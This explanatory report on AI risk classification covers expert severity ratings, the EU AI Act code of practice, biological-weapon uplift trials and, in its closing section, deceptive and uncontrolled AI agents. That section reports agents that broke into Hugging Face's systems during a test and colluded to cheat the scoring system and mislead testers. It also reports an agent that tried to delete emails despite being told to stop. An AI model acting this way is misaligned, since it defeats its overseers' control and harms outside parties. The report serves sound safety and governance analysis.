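In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published expert ratings of the 24 subdomains, though not of the individual risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each subdomain they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.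 "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

The experts answered once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address them.

| Subdomain | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
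|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new measures are taken. They also gave considerable probability to the middle levels of the severity scale. This makes sense, because each subdomain covers many possible events of varying severity. A false claim, for example, can mislead one patient or help to start a war. No single severity label could therefore separate a subdomain's catastrophes from its minor cases.

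Mean severity can obscure differences in the likelihood of catastrophe. False information has a higher mean severity than AI pursuing its own goals, although the experts thought it less likely to end in catastrophe. A regulator who worried mainly about the worst outcomes would rank AI pursuing its own goals higher.

The scale is rough in places. A loss of $50 billion falls between "severe" and "catastrophic" because the team raised the threshold for "catastrophic" after pilot tests but left the "severe" level unchanged. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, though both death tolls count as catastrophic. An expert could have rated environmental harm as catastrophic based on financial losses, and weapons as catastrophic based on deaths.

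The probabilities may well be too high. Experts rated only subjects they said they knew, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Past research has also found that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but their threshold was far stricter, at around 800 million deaths, so the gap between their estimates and the experts' is hard to interpret. The percentages also cannot be added together, especially since two of the top three subdomains overlap.

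The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* now show the ratings for all 24 subdomains. Someone who looks up a particular risk in the repository can therefore see how experts rated its subdomain as a whole, but still not how bad that risk would be.

### From categories to action

Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for developers reviewing a design and for auditors. For catastrophic risks, this would improve on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, since a team that works through the whole list will at least consider weapons, misaligned goals and self-proliferation. Developers and auditors would also need something like the companies' capability thresholds, because the list does not cover what to test or what result should stop a release. Saeri and colleagues asked experts who should act, but not which measures would work. The experts gave most of the responsibility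 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The categories have proved easier to use for comparing laws and policies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which researchers from CSET and the MIT initiative compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* has since extended the classification to more than 1,000 documents, using a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026.

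The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents most often covered security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work and culture, power centralization, and environmental harm. Weapons, dangerous capabilities, and AI pursuing its own goals are in neither group. These findings therefore don't support the claim that lawmakers ignore catastrophic risks, or the claim that they concentrate on them.

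The results are only a rough guide. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal proposals, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the world. The language model also tends to overestimate coverage in documents that use the language of governance, which may partly explain why "governance failure" ranks so high. The team is still systematically checking the model's accuracy.

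Experts and lawmakers differ most clearly on power centralization. Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked it fourth for severity and estimated an 11% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures, yet it is among the subdomains with the least document coverage. The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, because AGORA collects only documents that deal directly with AI and so could omit a general competition law that would restrain a dominant AI company.

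## Systemic risk in the European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, uses one legal term, "systemic risk", for dangers ranging from weapons attacks to violations of fundamental rights. Companies with the most advanced AI models must assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models, so the term's meaning determines which harms they have to look for. The experts who drafted a code of practice under the Act had to turn the term into a list of risks, and they changed their minds about whether to include discrimination alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

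### What the law means by systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many tasks. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

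This definition combines two approaches that most schemes keep separate. It lists what may be harmed, like a harm taxonomy, and sets a condition about capabilities, like a company's extreme-risk framework. Biased hiring software plainly harms fundamental rights, but it is debatable whether that harm is specific to advanced models, since much simpler software has also been biased.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold. In either case, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

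*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The Commission had appointed these independent experts to chair the drafting. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, but the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

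In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they wrote that chapter for about five to 15 companies. They worried that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

### Four named risks and an open list

Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four "specified" risks.

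| Specified risk | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious actors to obtain |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
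| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

Loss of control has its own entry in the Code, but not in the MIT repository. The Code refers to risks "from" humans losing control, which suggests that it treats the loss as a hazard. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. Its definition of deception includes sandbagging, which is missing from DeepMind's harm lists.

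The Code's entry on loss of control refers to "a model", so it is a better fit for a single system that nobody can stop than for a society that gradually hands decisions to many systems. Chin, who cites the Code's list, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, privacy violations, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Many of these would fit easily into Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy.

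The Code lists the sources of risk separately from the harms. Sources include capabilities, such as evading human oversight; "propensities", or tendencies, such as discriminatory bias and power-seeking; and circumstances, such as the number of users. This separation, which the MIT repository does not make, lets a company trace several harms to one capability without treating the capability as another harm.

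### Speed, cascades and irreversibility

To decide whether a risk is systemic, a company considers three essential characteristics, which restate the legal definition, and six contributing ones. Two of the contributing characteristics are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities and that it grows with its reach. The other four describe how the harm would unfold:

- **High velocity:** the risk can materialize rapidly, "potentially outpacing mitigations".
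- **Compounding or cascading:** it can "trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions".
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** it creates lasting changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or that are permanent.
- **Asymmetric impact:** a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

These characteristics help to distinguish a pandemic from an upsetting advert, but the Code does not specify how quickly a risk must develop to count as fast, or how many of the characteristics it needs. An engineered pandemic would probably have all six. Discrimination is harder to judge because it may build up slowly through thousands of separate decisions, or one faulty update to a widely used model could spread it across many employers within days.

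The Code has no common scale of severity. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can express these estimates as numbers or as words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could therefore describe the same risk differently, and the regulator would have to compare their reasoning as well as their ratings.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

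The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. They included large-scale discrimination, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in December, cut its list of systemic risks to five and narrowed the entry on discrimination to "large-scale, illegal discrimination". One of its examples was a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products built from it. The draft put privacy violations and child sexual abuse material on a second list, which companies only had to consider.

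The chairs also said they had chosen the five using the legal definition, characteristics such as irreversibility, and three practical criteria: whether international guidance recognized a risk, whether developers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown that such an assessment was possible. Discrimination easily met the practical criteria, since bias was among the most heavily tested problems in generative AI, as Rauh and colleagues had found.

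The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It also signed *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the EU's technology commissioner, with groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19. The letter pointed out that lawmakers who had negotiated the Act shared these concerns. CAIDP, a policy organisation, called the change "unacceptable".

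According to these critics, the drafters had several reasons. The law requires a systemic risk to arise from high-impact capabilities, and the drafters thought that discrimination generally did not. They also thought that such harms appear more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models, and that other laws would deal with them better. Finally, they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

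In response to the legal argument, CDT said that a model's reach matters as well as its novelty, since a very widely used model can amplify an old harm. The Act's introductory text also mentions harmful bias as an example of systemic risk, which shows that lawmakers had discrimination in mind. But the drafters' reading is closer to the definition itself, which requires a risk to meet the condition about capabilities as well as the one about impact.

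CDT's other answer accepts the drafters' test. CDT cites research in which larger language models processed African American English better but also showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern holds for other groups, some discrimination grows with capability. One study of dialect can't establish this for discrimination in general, but it is a good reason to test advanced models for the pattern.

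The drafters' argument about other laws has since weakened. CDT pointed out that most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, and that a product built on a risky model may fall outside them. The EU's rules for online platforms require only very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The rules for standalone systems will apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The argument has held up better for sexual imagery, because a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or explicit images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

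Some objections came from industry. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the first draft, argues that companies would spend so much effort on the listed risks that they would neglect risks with better evidence. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, the company was still unhappy with the selection of risks. This is the usual argument for focusing on documented harms, made here by a company that would have to follow the rules.

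The final Code is a compromise. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but companies must now actively look for risks to fundamental rights, which partly meets the letter's request for a "process of risk investigation and discovery". Harmful manipulation also covers some discrimination, since its definition mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics.

### Two risks in one procedure

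Suppose a company is about to release a model that thousands of employers will use to rank job applicants. In early tests, it ranks women below equally qualified men. The model can also work unsupervised for days, and the company wants to know whether it might evade attempts to shut it down. The Code treats the bias and the possible evasion of shutdown differently from the start.

| Step | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination |
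|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | The company must include it | The company must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |
| Analyse it | Write scenarios, test the model, estimate probability and severity, and monitor the model after release | The same, if the company has decided that the risk is systemic |
| Set limits | Define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached | Define such tiers or, if they do not suit the risk, other criteria |
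| Look ahead | Estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | The same, but only if the company uses tiers |
| Decide | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The same, if the risk is systemic |
| Report a serious incident | Within five days if a model copies its own weights out of secure storage | Within 15 days if the model's involvement leads to a breach of fundamental rights law |

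The largest difference is in the first row. The company could argue that earlier models had the same bias, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. It would then have no duty under this procedure to limit the bias or delay the release. Its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would still have to describe how it identified risks, so the AI Office could question the company's initial decision.

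If the company does classify the discrimination as systemic, its duties become much stricter. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators as well as run its own tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. The extreme-risk frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such rule for discrimination. The Code shows that one procedure can cover both discrimination and extreme risks, if people are willing to include both.

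The limits for the two risks would differ in kind. For loss of control, the company might set a tier at the point where a model can copy itself to outside computers without detection. For discrimination, it might set a maximum gap between the rankings of matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Both are measurable, but the second describes a tendency rather than an ability. This may be why the Code allows criteria other than capabilities for risks outside the four, although it also lets companies add tendencies to a tier based on capabilities.

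Companies must report serious incidents whether or not they had classified the risk as systemic. They must report a model's escape even if nobody has been hurt, a case that Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm could not cover. However, the deadlines are a poor guide to severity. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report deaths, regardless of how many people died.

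Companies can adapt their existing extreme-risk frameworks to much of this procedure. METR (2025) gives an example framework organized around the Code's four specified risks, with a process for identifying other systemic risks.

### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was not listed, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that other parts of the Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation". So at least one company found the rules on catastrophic risk easier to accept than those on transparency and copyright.

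Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the law. Companies that sign gain more legal certainty, though following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the Commission's AI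 safety unit.

An incident in July had already shown why the reporting rules matter. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems on their own. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitments, since the Code allows five days to report a cyber attack. The incident belongs under both cyber offence and loss of control, so the compulsory list already covered it.

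On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

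The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. The answers could show whether any company has classified discrimination as a systemic risk. Outsiders may not find out, because the Code only requires companies to publish summaries of their risk reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

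## AI help with biological weapons

Nearly every scheme that mentions catastrophe includes biological weapons. They are among the European Code's four compulsory risks, the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set thresholds for them, and the MIT repository has a subdomain for weapons and mass harm. If a scheme has trouble with this risk, the cause is probably not the lack of a name for it. In the feared case, someone wants to kill many people by spreading a disease but lacks some of the knowledge to do it, and an AI model supplies it. Nobody has documented a mass-casualty attack of this kind.

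### Recording an attack that has not happened

A harm-based scheme can correctly classify deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack as physical harm and, if it also sorts by cause, the attack as malicious use. A scheme limited to documented harms cannot include the attack until it happens. One that accepts anticipated harms can list it in advance, as DeepMind's researchers did in 2023. But the entry would not distinguish a model that provides less information than a school textbook from one that can do a virologist's job.

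A hazard-based scheme lists this risk as a person with harmful intent who gains the means to act on it. Chin treats the model's capability as the hazard, and notes that humans cause this risk intentionally and that misuse leads directly to harm. For intentional risks, Chin recommends measures such as checking customers' identities, disrupting malicious use and protecting models from theft. Chin labels the risk's reach "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on people directly involved, which is odd because the victims of an epidemic would mostly be strangers to the attacker.

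A capability-based scheme lists this risk as the model giving a person meaningful help beyond what they could get from a search engine or a textbook. Researchers call this extra help "uplift".

Hazards and capabilities both exist before any attack, so both entries can be made before one happens. Researchers can measure how much AI helps by giving volunteers safe tasks that require some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon.

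Intent is harder to observe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used the company's models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Research like theirs can help develop vaccines as well as weapons, and scientists in a secret weapons programme may not know what their work is for.

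A taxonomy of documented harms would leave these cases out, because nobody has reported an injury. A hazard-based scheme could include them, but the analyst would have to guess the user's intent. An analyst of capabilities doesn't need to guess intent and can ask only how much the model helped. In one case, Anthropic judged that its models gave limited, mainly clerical help because its safeguards had confined the researcher to weaker ones.

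### Trials with and without a model

To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that earlier public studies had mostly tested planning and information retrieval on paper. They ran a much larger trial in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based problems. In April 2026, Anthropic published trials of its model Claude Mythos Preview with trained biologists.

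| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices: 77 with models, 76 with the internet only | Hands-on laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computer tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours | People with models were 4.16 times more accurate |
| Anthropic, written plans | PhD-level biologists: 12 with the new model, 10 with an older one, 6 with the internet only | Write a complete laboratory plan in 16 hours | An average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18 with the new model, and 6.6 with the older one; the internet-only group did significantly worse than the new model's users |
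| Anthropic, catastrophic scenarios | Ten PhD-level biologists, all with the new model | Devise a detailed plan in up to 16 hours | Graders found no plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed |

Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, but no technical training beyond safety, and set them tasks that resembled stages in producing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without safety filters. Only four people in the group with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

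With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

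People with access to models also got further through most tasks, even when they did not finish. But they became less confident in the models over the eight weeks, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

This seems to suggest that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation. For the paper, a team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One laboratory task began with choices that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly, but the team found that only 29 had used an approach that could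 have worked. Twelve of those 29 went on to succeed.

Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. The success rate of 12 in 29 may overstate the novices' ability, since those who made the right choices were perhaps more able to begin with. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the null result may already be out of date.

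Zhang and colleagues found a large effect with models from roughly the same period. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training, and each typically did one long task under one condition. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts also answered, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of what the models could do.

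Since the two teams used similar models, the gap between their results probably comes mostly from the difference between answering hard questions about an experiment and doing the experiment. The study by Zhang and colleagues could also have inflated the effect, because participants knew which condition they were in and a few found some of the questions online.

The participants in Anthropic's trials had much more training and used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Nobody produced a complete plan. Any one critical error would have made a plan fail, and Anthropic had decided in advance to consider the result notable only if the average fell below 1.8 such errors. The groups were too small to reliably show small differences. People who used Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial made fewer critical errors than people who used its successor, Opus 4.6, but they also had an extra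 day to spread out their 16 hours of work.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic first used its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and before Hong and colleagues began their laboratory trial. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but the model did clearly better in tests than its predecessor, and the company could no longer rule this out.

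Uplift trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company's Jared Kaplan described novices' performance with Opus 4 as "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only eight to ten participants, so such evidence could justify suspicion more easily than a firm conclusion.

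The safeguards included separate AI models that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of biological information. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around the safeguards and tightened its security against theft of the model's weights. It also said it might return to the weaker standard if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI took an equivalent step two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classified the new agent as "High" for biological and chemical capability, but acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending potentially unsafe ones to experts for review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then gave its model gpt-5-thinking the same classification.

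Anthropic has since become more certain about help with known weapons and less certain about new ones. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It still placed the model below the threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty".

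These conclusions rest heavily on expert opinion. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the September decision and found that it came mostly from sessions in which people probed the model and judged its advice. In similar sessions for the April model, more than a dozen specialists scored the model's help from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. These scores are useful, but a specialist may find it hard to judge how much the same answer would help a beginner.

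*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August 2026 because its safeguards had been stopping too much legitimate work. The company continued to block research with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to a version with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

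Vetting could disadvantage scientists at small or little-known institutions, who may find it harder to prove they are legitimate. Shelby and colleagues would call this an allocative harm if it fell mainly on marginalized groups. A harm taxonomy is therefore useful for examining the safeguards as well as the attack, including who loses access, which a capability test wouldn't show.

### Skill, materials and institutions

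Critics of model tests argue that, besides information, an attacker needs materials, equipment, somewhere to work and "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people acquire by doing experiments. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people took the null result of the laboratory trial as confirmation of this view. The work may be even harder for an attacker than it was in the trial, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks.

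This argument is sociotechnical because it attributes the danger to a model in combination with the suppliers who sell materials, the institutions that control laboratories and the colleagues who pass on skills. Weidinger and colleagues made the same point about misinformation. Trials with volunteers cover human interaction, the middle of Weidinger and colleagues' three layers, but none of these trials tested whether a supplier would refuse a suspicious order or how quickly a health service would notice an outbreak. Anthropic concedes that practical skill, operational constraints and access to materials are difficult to quantify, and that tests of a model's capability can't show that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon.

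However, the argument doesn't show that the risk is small. Social barriers can weaken without any change in the model, for example if a supplier stops checking its customers. They can also be strengthened, which would give some protection even against attackers who use no AI. An assessor who looked only at the model would miss both possibilities.

The barrier of practical skill may also be lower than critics think. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and other SecureBio scientists write that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience for its security. They draw on their own years of laboratory work, so their claim is more informed opinion than measurement. The trial gives it mixed support. More than half of the novices without an AI model grew cells, which experts had expected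 beginners to find difficult, but other tasks proved harder than expected.

Even people who accept that the evidence is weak can defend the safeguards as a precaution. A company that blocks too many questions can relax its filters later, as Anthropic did, but it can't undo the deaths if it blocks too few and someone starts an epidemic. Fortune quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although the company couldn't say for sure that the agent was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

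Precaution is a good reason to act before there is proof, but it doesn't settle how much to restrict. Almost any advance in biology could contribute to some imaginable disaster, and blocking all of them would delay medicines. Anthropic and OpenAI limited the argument by defining a threshold and applying safeguards when test results made it plausible that a model had reached it. That seems reasonable if they keep testing and are willing to loosen the safeguards as well as tighten them.

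The difficulty with biological misuse therefore lies in judging its severity and the evidence for it. "Biological weapons" covers both a failed attempt that injures only the attacker and an epidemic that kills millions. The trials do little to separate these outcomes, because researchers counted completed tasks, correct answers or critical errors, none of which translates into a number of deaths. In its expert sessions, Anthropic instructed specialists to explore biological events significantly worse than COVID-19, then asked how much the model had helped. A harm taxonomy could record both the scale of the scenario and the measured uplift, but someone would still have to judge how likely an attacker was to cause harm on that scale.

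## Deceptive and uncontrolled AI agents

An AI agent can cause harm that nobody intended, whereas in a biological attack a person intends the harm and a model helps them. The agent can do this by breaking its instructions or by giving its operators a false account of its work. Safety researchers worry that agents that misbehave like this in small matters will also do so in large ones, where people may be unable to stop them. Most of this misbehaviour has so far done little or no lasting damage, so people who keep records of AI harm have to decide whether to include it.

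The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the most closely studied case. During a test of their skill at cyber attacks, the agents obtained answers to the test from Hugging Face's live systems before the company detected and contained the intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two investigations published on the same day in August, a 37-page one by OpenAI and a 91-page one by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

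Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes METR and Redwood's findings. About 1,200 agents took part in unsanctioned activity over a week. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat throughout the test, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept cheated answers as genuine. The agents broke rules, tried to mislead their testers' software and acted outside their operators' control, but they did not physically injure anyone.

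### What counts as an incident

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes actual from potential harm in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a graver form of these harms, such as a death, and a disaster disrupts a whole community or society. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The definitions therefore cover dangerous events that have not yet caused harm, as well as catastrophes.

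*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework for coding individual cases, developed at CSET, a Georgetown research centre. The framework requires four elements: an entity, such as a person or company; a harm event or harm issue that it experiences; an AI system; and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Harm definitely occurred in a harm event, whereas in a harm issue it was reasonably probable but did not occur. A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent. Problems that developers find in testing, such as self-driving cars' difficulty detecting lanes in snow, can also count as harm issues.

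Volunteers and editors turn news reports into records for the AI Incident Database. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines incidents to include both harm and "near harm", in which an AI system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something independent of the system prevented it. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its own safeguard worked.

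These definitions would classify an agent's misbehaviour roughly as follows.

| Situation | OECD | CSET | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | Incident | Harm event | Incident |
| An outsider cuts off an agent just before it does damage | Hazard | Near miss | Incident, as near harm |
| A built-in safeguard stops the agent | Hazard | Harm issue, perhaps a near miss | Usually not an incident |
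| An agent cheats in a test, with no effect outside it | Hazard, if it could plausibly lead to harm | Harm issue, if harm was reasonably probable | Usually not an incident |

All three schemes can therefore record some dangerous behaviour that Shelby and colleagues' definition of harm would exclude. But whether the AI Incident Database records an event can depend on who stopped the agent. This rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards worked. Someone studying loss of control would still want to know about an event regardless of who stopped the agent, since the agent's behaviour is the same either way.

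The threshold is otherwise fairly low. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists a case in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite instructions to stop.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and adopts one that includes near misses. Applying such a definition to news reports is difficult. According to the AI Incident Database, when CSET coded 100 cases with an early version of its scheme, it found 41 that had caused harm, 15 near misses, and 44 that were unclear or unknown.

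Hoffmann and Frase also expect the database to underrepresent events that happen before deployment, because developers rarely publish details of how they build their systems. Hugging Face disclosed the July breach, which began in an internal test, five days before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models. Outsiders might never have heard about the agents if they had stayed on OpenAI's computers.

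### One breach in three schemes

The OECD also runs a monitor that automatically collects news reports and labels each event as an incident or a hazard. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views. At least four of the monitor's records cover the Hugging Face breach, and they differ on whether anyone came to harm.

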